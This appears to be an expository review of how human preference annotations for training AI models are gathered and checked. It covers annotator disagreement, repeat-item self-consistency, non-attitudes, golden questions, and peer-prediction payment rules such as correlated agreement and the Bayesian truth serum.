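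Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on task design than on the item. Some mismatch is inevitable with only two annotators, because an item that divides a population may not divide the two people who judge it. But the same pair judged each item both times, so a stable difference in taste should have shown up twice. The low overlap suggests that much of the disagreement came from the format or from answers that vary between occasions.

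Format can also affect overall agreement. For aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found more agreement with comparisons than with single ratings. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Comparing two responses removes such differences in how raters use the scale, which may matter more in some tasks than in others.

Perfect agreement within a small group of annotators doesn't show that another group would give the same answer. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) selected the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different answers on 23.6% of these comparisons and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

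These differences mostly cancelled out when Jha used the answers to rank six AI models, and both groups produced the same ranking. But Jha estimates that changing the annotators would alter a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. Reward models learn from the individual comparisons, so they are more exposed to these differences than a short ranking is.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the items. Pairs of models usually agreed with a kappa above 0.8, much more than the students did, but the models disagreed on almost entirely different items than people did. High agreement can come from similar training or from copying, in which case it is weak evidence about human opinion.

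### Noise to reduce or judgement to keep

Kraus and Kroll argue that better methods can remove part of the disagreement, and they recommend pilot studies, practice rounds, clear instructions and short sessions. How much disagreement should remain depends on the task. Annotators should almost never disagree about how often a name appears in a document, but identifying sexist language draws on their beliefs and experience. In such cases Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement and measure it.

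They also warn against treating agreement as the goal. They retell a story in which researchers wrote such detailed rules for classifying violence on television that annotators agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which does not match what viewers mean by violence.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object more fundamentally to treating consensus as truth. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and argue that majority voting erases the judgement of minorities. For example, people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, so a majority drawn from other groups can outvote those with the most relevant experience. In one study they cite, changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about toxic comments. They also describe workers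 who suppress their own views and guess what the client wants because they fear not being paid.

The review's claim that high agreement scores require eliminating dissenting annotators or labels is too strong, because people agree on easy questions anyway. The claim does fit how HelpSteer2 was filtered. The review also can't show how much disagreement is minority judgement, partly because its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism", which favor papers that support its argument. One of its examples supports the case for better methods. Disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones reached 71%, and Munir and colleagues say discussion among local experts can resolve it.

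Still, training on a single combined answer hides real divisions, whatever their cause. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. It scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed, and almost as far apart, 1.34 points, where some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

Keeping every answer doesn't solve the problem either, since some are careless. Patterns in the disagreement are a better way to tell careless answers from differences in taste. If annotators differ in taste, the same people or groups should depart from the majority in similar ways across many items, whereas random answers would be unrelated to who gave them. Checking this requires datasets that record who gave each answer.

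### What a few answers can say about a population

Two answers per item are enough to estimate average agreement across thousands of items, but not how people divide on any one of them. If 70% of a population prefers response A, three randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 37% of the time, and a majority will choose B 22% of the time. Even with ten annotators, seven of whom choose A, the share of the population that prefers A could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

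Few preference datasets have even that many raters per item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, another dataset meant to capture diverse views, only one person rated each conversation, so it is impossible to calculate agreement.

More detailed answers can partly make up for having fewer annotators. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 people to predict the distribution of the other 19 people's answers. The simpler of two methods averaged the available answers and pulled the result towards the survey's typical distribution. The other used a neural network trained on questions for which both groups'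 answers were known.

| Answer scale | Reduction in people needed with the neural network |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 6% |
| 5 points | About 44% |
| 11 points | About 54% |

On the five-point scale, the network needed about ten people to match the result of averaging 18 people's ratings. It can learn, for example, that one annotator is usually harsh, so a mildly positive rating from that person suggests that others will rate the item highly. Averaging doesn't use such patterns. Yes-or-no answers, and graded preferences reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", contain too little detail to reveal them.

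The method needs many answers to some questions before it can reduce the number needed for the rest. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items and 20 annotators each, or 200,000 answers. Collecting 20 extra answers on each of 1,000 items for training would let the developer use 14 annotators per item instead of 20, or 160,000 answers in total. That calculation assumes the same people answer every item, which is unrealistic at this scale. The network also learns to predict recorded answers, including any that annotators chose at random.

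## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

Showing one person the same comparison twice can help separate carelessness from taste, which agreement between annotators cannot do. Two annotators could match 68% of the time because each flips a coin on 40% of the items and they otherwise agree, or because both answer carefully but opinion splits 80 to 20. In the first case, an annotator would also match their own earlier answers 68% of the time if their attention lapses at random each time, while in the second they would match them every time if their taste is stable.

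Self-consistency is the share of repeated items on which a person gives the same answer both times. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed research on language data and found that few researchers report self-consistency. In their own experiments, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

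The idea comes from research on public opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when a survey asked people the same political questions again, their earlier and later answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents' answers looked random, which suggested that they had no opinion to measure. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this work, write that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers.

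A changed answer doesn't prove that someone has no opinion. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when they have to express one, out of whatever seems relevant at that moment. For example, people react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although they mean the same thing. The political scientist John Zaller similarly argued that people hold many considerations about a political issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from the ones that come to mind first.

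On this view, an annotator who chooses response A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be defensible. They object to treating these answers like non-attitudes, which contain no preference, or like answers that change with the wording of the question or the order of the responses. An opinion that someone already holds should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, or when the responses are reordered, so they propose testing all three. They also suggest checking whether a person takes a similar position on different items about the same value.

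### Checking annotators against an expert or against themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares repeated items with expert-based monitoring, the usual method, in which a manager or senior annotator judges some of an annotator's items and counts the matches. If the annotator has a commitment rate of η, the probability of a match is

$$P(\text{match with expert}) = \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

The quantity c̄ measures how strongly the expert and careful annotators prefer the same responses. For a single item it is

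$$c = 4\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where p is the probability that a careful annotator chooses response A and $p_e$ the probability that the expert does. The average over all items is c̄. It equals 1 if careful annotators and the expert always choose the same response, and 0 if either side is evenly split on every item. If the expert always chooses the more popular response but only 60% of careful people prefer it, c̄ is 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

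For an item that the same annotator judges twice, the probability of a match is

$$P(\text{match with own answer}) = \frac{1+\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Here δ measures how unstable careful answers are. A careful annotator changes their answer with probability δ/2, so they always repeat it if δ is 0 and match only half the time if δ is 1. With c̄ at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, the two checks give these results:

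| Commitment rate η | Matches with expert | Matches with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 86% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% |

To tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, a developer would need about 6,500 items judged by the expert, but only about 110 repeated items.

*How Humans Help LLMs* also calculates the limits of an ideal expert check, which uses the exact share of people who prefer each response. On three preference datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), even this check needs 100 to 500 inspected items per annotator to keep the risk of error reasonable. It needs fewer than 6,500 partly because it gives more weight to items with a clear favorite. On a fourth dataset, Skywork, most comparisons have a clear favorite and far fewer items are enough. If annotators each judge 1,000 items a week, inspecting several hundred items per annotator would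 make little sense, since the company could pay the experts to annotate instead.

A developer can reduce the number of items needed by mixing golden questions, which are comparisons with a clear answer, in with the ordinary ones. If 95% of careful people give the expected answer, c̄ rises to 4 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.9, which makes a golden question as informative as a repeated item with δ = 0.1. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends making golden questions look like ordinary items, and selects as candidates the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident.

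An experiment with 90 annotators compared golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". The golden questions better separated annotators who were accurate on the remaining items from those who were not. But golden questions have to be easy, so they reveal little about whether someone also takes care over hard questions.

The formula for repeated items assumes that δ is small and that an annotator who judged an item carefully once will do so again. Either assumption may be wrong. If attention varies independently from one judgment to the next, η in the formula becomes η², as it does for two different annotators. The annotator with a commitment rate of 0.8 would then give the same answer twice 79% of the time instead of 86%, and a developer using the original formula would estimate the rate at 0.64.

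### How often careful people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the sides switched at random to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 52 people in the larger of their two studies.

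Participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on three uncontroversial pairs, but 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer 76% of the time when shown a pair twice, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.48.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these changes. Boerstler and colleagues excluded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. On the controversial pairs, people also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. They changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. This suggests that they were paying attention and found these choices difficult.

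So δ depends on the question. In the kidney study, careful people were very stable on the pairs that nearly everyone agreed about and much less stable on the pairs that divided them. This counts against an advantage that *How Humans Help LLMs* claims for repeated items, that they work equally well however divided opinion is. An annotator who happens to receive many divisive items would look less committed than one who receives easy ones. To compare annotators fairly, a developer should repeat the same items for all of them, or at least items of similar difficulty.

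Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. Even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, agreement was only 89%, because a single session doesn't contain enough choices to determine the rule exactly. Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore be variation within each person.

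Preferences between AI responses may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better, but chance could easily produce that difference in such a small sample.

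If all ten people were fully careful, a match rate of 68% implies a δ of 0.64. Annotators with commitment rates of 0.8 and 1 would then match themselves 64% and 68% of the time, and telling them apart would take about 1,900 repeated items instead of 110. This estimate of δ is probably too high, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat the choice. Some participants may also have been careless. Still, δ could be several times larger than 0.1, and a developer should measure it before setting a pass mark.

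### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in existing data. Most preference datasets rarely show the same person an item twice, so the researchers used two datasets in which the same person rated several similar items. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses in their own conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100.

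Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings. They kept pairs of prompts with a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a person's two ratings inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs of ratings | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
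|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These percentages are not rates of changed answers. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator may have liked one response better, which is what the ratings are meant to record.

The PRISM total is also uncertain. An appendix to the paper reports that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. The paper's average difference between ratings, 23.7 points, fits this higher figure better. If only a fifth of the pairs were at least 15 points apart, those pairs would have to differ by about 60 points on average to produce an overall average of 23.7. The larger count probably includes many pairs of different responses to the same prompt, so 55% is not a good estimate of instability either.

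The 673 PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs equivalent, but in the other four they expected people to rate one request as more harmful. For example, they expected a higher rating for a request about pupils' personal details than for one about how a school records grades. By the definitions in the appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected.

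The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. On these, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing. On average, annotators rated the first wording 15 points higher. Random clicking would not push ratings in one direction, so the wording must have influenced many people.

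It is less clear whether this is a mistake. The first request asked how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the second asked how to "maximize reactor power output". A careful person might think the second sounds more like an engineer's question. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline requests, so people are probably less consistent on this dataset than on typical safety questions.

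### Four kinds of response

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 involved the same prompt, response and AI model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand into four types.

| Type | What it means | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
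| Measurement artifact | The person misread the task or the response | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that is still forming | 1 | Use for training |

In the most striking example of a non-attitude, one annotator rated the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In an example of a constructed preference, another annotator gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The response could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. In one measurement artifact, the AI model only repeated the prompt, and the annotator rated this 47 one time and 1 the other.

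The 44 cases can illustrate the four types but not show how common they are, because the sample contains only ratings that had changed. The researchers also sorted the cases partly by whether they thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content. They then cite as support that they classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. This result is close to circular, because they had used the type of content to sort the cases. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

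The cases also don't support the paper's claim that these problems are common for the value judgements that matter most in AI training. Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 concerned generic content and seven concerned factual questions. The clearest evidence of missing opinions comes from greetings, and developers have little to learn from opinions about those. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, and none of those was a non-attitude.

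### Removing inconsistent annotators

PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to study how inconsistency affects a whole dataset. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within each theme. They divided this by the variance in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general.

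Annotators with a ratio below the median rated the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, so counting everyone equally makes harmful requests look less harmful. Because the 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, removing the inconsistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. In their abstract, they describe the full 13 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

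An annotator can get a low ratio just by being strict, so a low ratio doesn't mean that they would repeat their answers. Suppose one annotator rates five requests about self-harm 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and another rates them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. The variances are 20 and about 560. If each person's ratings of all requests have a variance of 900, the ratios are 0.02 and 0.63. The strict annotator seems far more consistent because the scale ends at 100 and their ratings bunch there. Yet both might give the same ratings again the next day. Dividing by each person's own variance would correct for this only if their ratings bunched to the same degree on every theme.

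The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgement of whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 judgements (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The published figure probably adds the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

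Many of the requests were deliberately borderline, so any filter that kept the stricter annotators would cause some reversals. Comparing the result with those from randomly chosen halves of the annotators, and from a strict and a lenient half, would show how much of it is due to consistency. Without these comparisons, the simulation shows that the choice of annotators matters for borderline requests, but not that the remaining annotators' judgements are more genuine.

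### Carelessness or no opinion

A simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently. Passing a few checks is weak evidence of attention, because someone who pays attention 80% of the time will usually pass. The effect of wording is stronger evidence against carelessness, at least for the reactor requests. Carelessness could explain the "Hello" ratings equally well, since an annotator is most likely to stop reading at a greeting.

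For a single rating, the distinction hardly matters, because neither a careless click nor a non-attitude contains information about the response. But it does affect the remedy, since better pay or closer monitoring might make people more careful but wouldn't give them an opinion they don't have.

Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that reward models could handle this with a separate noise level for each annotator and item. They argue that a noise level can't distinguish a response that contains no preference from one that depends on the wording, and that unstable annotators err in one direction instead of scattering evenly. The first argument seems right, but the second is only as reliable as the variance ratio it is based on. They also address the objection that errors average out in large datasets. They argue that systematic errors may not, but concede that nobody knows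 how widespread the problem is.

Repeating items is cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, who would match about 10 times out of 20, but too few to separate annotators with match rates of 86% and 95%, who would typically match 17 and 19 times. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the variance ratio, so screening people in advance can't replace repeating items.

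Whether filtering by consistency improves a trained model is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question, and *How Humans Help LLMs* relies on earlier experiments with artificial noise to link annotation quality to model performance. Removing inconsistent annotators could also do harm if it mostly removes people who received hard items or rate more leniently.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) provides the closest positive evidence, although its method doesn't use repetition. Cai and Li wanted to learn from the choices of ordinary chatbot users, whom a company can't require to answer twice. They generated each pair of responses with a stronger and a weaker model, and estimated each user's attentiveness from how often the user chose the stronger model's response. Training only on data from users who seemed attentive improved the resulting model.

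This method requires knowing how often careful people prefer the stronger model, because users' choices alone can't distinguish a weak preference from a lack of attention. It would also classify a sincere preference for the weaker model's style as inattention, an error that repeating items would avoid.

### What repetition cannot detect

An annotator can give the same answer every time and still interpret the question differently from other annotators. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a repeat test would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

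Some evidence suggests that stable differences of this kind are common. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, and attributed much of the disagreement to differences in interpretation that persist from item to item. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were in meaning. They agreed with each other only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33), but their own ratings were highly stable when the same pairs reappeared later in reverse order.

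Asking the same question twice also can't distinguish a careful person who is torn from a careless one. Someone who finds two responses equally good will match their earlier answer half the time, just like someone flipping a coin. Response times might help, since participants in the kidney study slowed down when they were torn, and a careless annotator has no reason to.

Shortcuts can make a careless annotator look perfectly consistent. If an annotator always clicks on the left-hand response, their two answers will always match when the order stays the same and never match when the developer reverses it. Random answers would match half the time in either case, so reversing the order reveals the habit. It doesn't reveal a habit of picking the longer response, but a golden question in which the longer response is clearly worse would. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes paying bonuses based on monitoring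 results such as self-consistency. Under such a scheme, an annotator could earn the full bonus by always choosing the longer response without reading either one.

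## Scoring answers by what they reveal about other people's answers

An annotator who always picks the longer response passes a repeat test, so a company might instead pay annotators for matching one another, a rule researchers call output agreement. It is one of the peer prediction methods, which score a person's answers by their statistical relation to other people's answers, without using ground truth.

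Paying annotators when their answers match, a method called output agreement, rewards conformity. Suppose an annotator finds a reply offensive on a task where she normally expects only 10% of people to object, and her own reaction may raise that estimate to 25%. By her estimate, she would still match a randomly chosen peer 75% of the time by answering "harmless" and only 25% of the time by answering honestly. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that output agreement encourages honesty only if everyone expects their own opinion to be the most common one. On subjective questions, people with unusual tastes often know that their opinion isn't the most common.

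The rule also gives high scores to annotators who make no judgement at all, because if they all answer "harmless" to everything, they match every time. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) say the two main problems for any such scheme are stopping people from coordinating on uninformative answers and persuading those who expect to be in the minority to report what they think.

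### Subtracting the matches that need no judgement

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule for questions with two possible answers that addresses both problems. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended it to any number of answers and called the result correlated agreement. For two answers, it works like this:

1. Two annotators each answer several questions, at least one of them in common.
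2. The company picks a shared question without telling them which. Each annotator gains a point if their answers to it match.
3. The company picks another question that the first annotator answered and a different one that the second answered. Each annotator loses a point if these two answers match.

A match on two different questions can't come from a shared judgement, so it shows how often the annotators' general habits produce matches. The expected score is

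$$P(\text{match on the same question}) - P(\text{match on different questions})$$

| Annotators | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 80% agreement, each option chosen half the time | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Flipping coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always picking the same option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

This is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. Dividing 0.30 by the largest possible improvement over chance, 0.50, gives the kappa of 0.60 from the earlier example. Peer prediction adds a theory of how people will answer if the score determines their pay.

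Annotators with lower commitment rates get lower scores. If all careful people would agree and each option wins half the time, the expected score is half the product of the two annotators' rates, so someone who judges half as many items with care gets half the score with the same peers. Differences in taste also lower the score. If opinion splits 80 to 20 on every item, two careful people match only 68% of the time and score 0.18 instead of 0.5. Even with fully careful peers, a developer would then need about 1,900 shared comparisons per annotator to tell a commitment rate of 0.8 from a rate of 1 with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

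With more than two possible answers, counting exact matches can be a mistake. Someone who gives a response four stars may have good reason to expect five stars from a peer. Correlated agreement therefore asks which pairs of answers occur together on the same question more often than on different questions. For answers i and j, it calculates

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

and counts the pair as a match if this difference is positive. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that the designer needs to know only the sign of each difference, not the full distribution. With many questions, the designer can also estimate the signs from the answers themselves.

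Shnayder and colleagues prove that correlated agreement is "informed truthful", meaning that no way of answering earns more on average than honesty, and answering without looking at the question earns strictly less. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists the conditions for this result: the participants are alike, the questions look alike in advance, and nobody can tell the bonus questions from the penalty questions.

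### The link to mutual information

For two careful annotators, the score of 0.30 is also the total variation distance of their answers from independence. Kong and Schoenebeck show that this is one case of a general principle. They propose paying each person the mutual information between their answers and a peer's. Replacing an honest answer with a coin flip, or merging two answers into one, cannot add information, so it cannot raise the payment. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule uses the total variation version of this payment.

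Like other measures of dependence, the score under this principle stays the same if everybody reports the opposite of what they think. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in certain settings, no truthful rule can pay an honest group more than a group that swaps the labels, unless the designer already knows something about the distribution of answers. But a whole workforce is unlikely to reverse its answers.

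It is less clear whether people would discover and use the empty strategies that these rules guard against. Shnayder and colleagues cite evidence they consider compelling that people do drift towards better-paid empty answers, but also a study in which this did not seem to be a problem. That study offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to coordinate on one.

### Bonuses with a cutoff

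The proof for correlated agreement concerns average scores, but companies often pay a bonus, or keep a worker on, only if the score exceeds a cutoff. Suppose two careful annotators with 80% agreement answer the same two questions. The company uses each question once as the bonus question and once as the penalty question, and the penalty compares the annotator's answer to the bonus question with the peer's answer to the other question. An honest annotator's final score is 1 with probability 32%, −1 with probability 2%, and otherwise 0. Someone who always picks the same option scores 0 every time. Honest answers score higher on average, but always picking the same option is safer if the company dismisses anyone with a negative score.

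Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which answering honestly gives an annotator the best chance of scoring above any given cutoff, a property they call stochastic dominance. For questions with two options, they propose enforced agreement, which gives each annotator a quota for each answer. If someone chooses A on 70 of 100 questions and the quota is 50, the company flips 20 of those answers at random before counting matches. Annotators then gain nothing by reporting the majority's answer too often. The dominance result requires people's answers to be positively correlated, and it does not extend to questions with more than two answers.

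### Surprisingly common answers

Correlated agreement needs several similar questions. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, can score people on a single question by using the same choice-prediction pairs as f-variety. It rewards answers that are surprisingly common, meaning more common than people predicted. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave answer k, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, a person who gave answer k receives

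$$\text{information score} = \log \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. Suppose those who prefer A expect 20% of people to prefer B, while those who prefer B expect 40%. Someone who prefers B believes that 40% of people will choose B and predict 40% for it, while the other 60% will predict 20%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 26%, so she expects B to be much more common, at 40%, than predicted. The table gives the scores each person expects, in base-2 logarithms, if they treat their best guess as the true share.

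| | Expected score for answering A | Expected score for answering B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| Person who prefers B | −0.25 | +0.60 |

Both expect to earn more by being honest, even though both believe that most people choose A. Under output agreement, the person who prefers B would do better to answer A.

A second component rewards accurate predictions. If $y_k$ is the share that a person predicted for answer k, that person also receives

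$$\text{prediction score} = \sum_k \bar{x}_k \log \frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. When the two components have equal weight, everyone's scores add up to zero, so *creating truth telling* (2016) describes a survey scored this way as a competitive contest. The scores can rank respondents, but their total is zero whether the group was careful or careless, so grading a whole dataset takes a different kind of score, such as the Gram determinant score.

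Prelec's proof assumes that there are infinitely many respondents and that people who hold the same opinion also hold the same beliefs about others. Later versions of the method work with small groups. Shnayder and colleagues object on more practical grounds that surveys asking for predictions are cumbersome and that people reason badly about probabilities.

In 2026, several researchers used peer prediction to evaluate or train AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Using scores from a 0.135-billion-parameter model, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recover most of the truthfulness it had lost through malicious training. Their basic proof assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs, and they relax this assumption by using a large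 and varied pool of models. Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to make a model less likely to give in to users. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* applies correlated agreement to federated learning, in which participants train a model together without sharing their data.

### Accurate predictors as credible respondents

Radas and Prelec used the prediction score alone to find credible individuals in surveys about new products. In their model, a product is either good or bad, and only credible respondents can tell which. Suppose 60% of all respondents would say they want to buy a product if it is good and 20% if it is bad, and good and bad products are equally common. Credible respondents will predict 60% for a good product and 20% for a bad one, while the others will predict 40% every time. Credible respondents therefore make the most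 accurate predictions, whether or not they want the product themselves.

Because real predictions don't separate so neatly, Radas and Prelec assumed that the scores came from two overlapping groups. They estimated each respondent's probability of belonging to the more accurate group and weighted the answers accordingly. They tested the method in three online experiments with recently crowdfunded products, such as a Bluetooth tracker.

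The first experiment had 166 participants and nine products, each at three prices. One group stated whether they would buy a product, and the other decided whether to enter a lottery that committed the winner to buying it. The correction reduced the average gap between intentions and lottery entries only from 12 to 11 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The second and third experiments, with 200 and 500 participants, actually sold the products. On average, 42% of people said they would buy a product and 5% did. One version of the correction lowered the estimate to 34%, which was a statistically significant improvement but still almost seven times the actual rate.

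The improvement may also come more from the false consensus effect than from credibility. By the formula for people who have observed only their own choice, buyers would predict that 67% of people will buy, and non-buyers would predict 33%. If 30% say they will buy, the non-buyers would look like excellent predictors even if they knew nothing about the product, and the method would discard mostly buyers.

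The first experiment's results fit this pattern. In the version that assumed normally distributed scores, the correction lowered all 16 intention rates that were below 50%. Of the seven above 60%, it raised four, left two unchanged and lowered one by two points. It therefore tended to strengthen the majority answer. In the other two experiments, most intention rates were below 50% and actual sales were lower still, so any method that strengthened the majority would usually have brought the estimates closer to sales. Credible people may also agree with each other more, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

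In their paper on f-variety, Chen and colleagues object that experts may not know the other people who answer the question. A professional comedian may have a well-founded opinion about two performers but no idea which one the public prefers. Radas and Prelec acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the people they identified as credible were better informed or more attentive. Their model also requires credible people to know a fact, the product's quality, and there may be no such fact for two poems about a goldfish.

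### Paying for comparisons through a third item

Correlated agreement treats different questions as unrelated, but comparisons often overlap. Someone who prefers response X to Y and Y to Z will probably prefer X to Z. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this overlap to score answers. Its bonus-penalty payment needs three annotators, who each compare only one pair.

Suppose the first annotator compares apologies X and Y. A second annotator compares a third apology, Z, with Y, and another compares Z with X. If X really is better than Y, then Z should beat Y more easily than it beats X. The rule pays the first annotator as follows:

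| Z against Y | Z against X | Payment for choosing X | Payment for choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z wins | X wins | +2 | −2 |
| Y wins | Z wins | −2 | +2 |
| Z wins | Z wins | 0 | 0 |
| Y wins | X wins | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the two peers' choices imply the order X, Z, Y, which supports choosing X. In the second row, they imply the reverse order. In the other rows, Z came out best or worst, which is no evidence about which of X and Y is better. If each choice is recorded as +1 or −1, the payment is $s_i s_j - s_i s_k$, where $s_i$ is the annotator's choice and $s_j$ and $s_k$ are the peers' choices.

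If X, Z and Y have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1, Z beats Y 73% of the time and X 27% of the time. The expected payment is 0.92 for choosing X and −0.92 for choosing Y. If Z scored 3, well above both, choosing X would still earn about 0.20 on average. An annotator who flips a coin earns zero on average.

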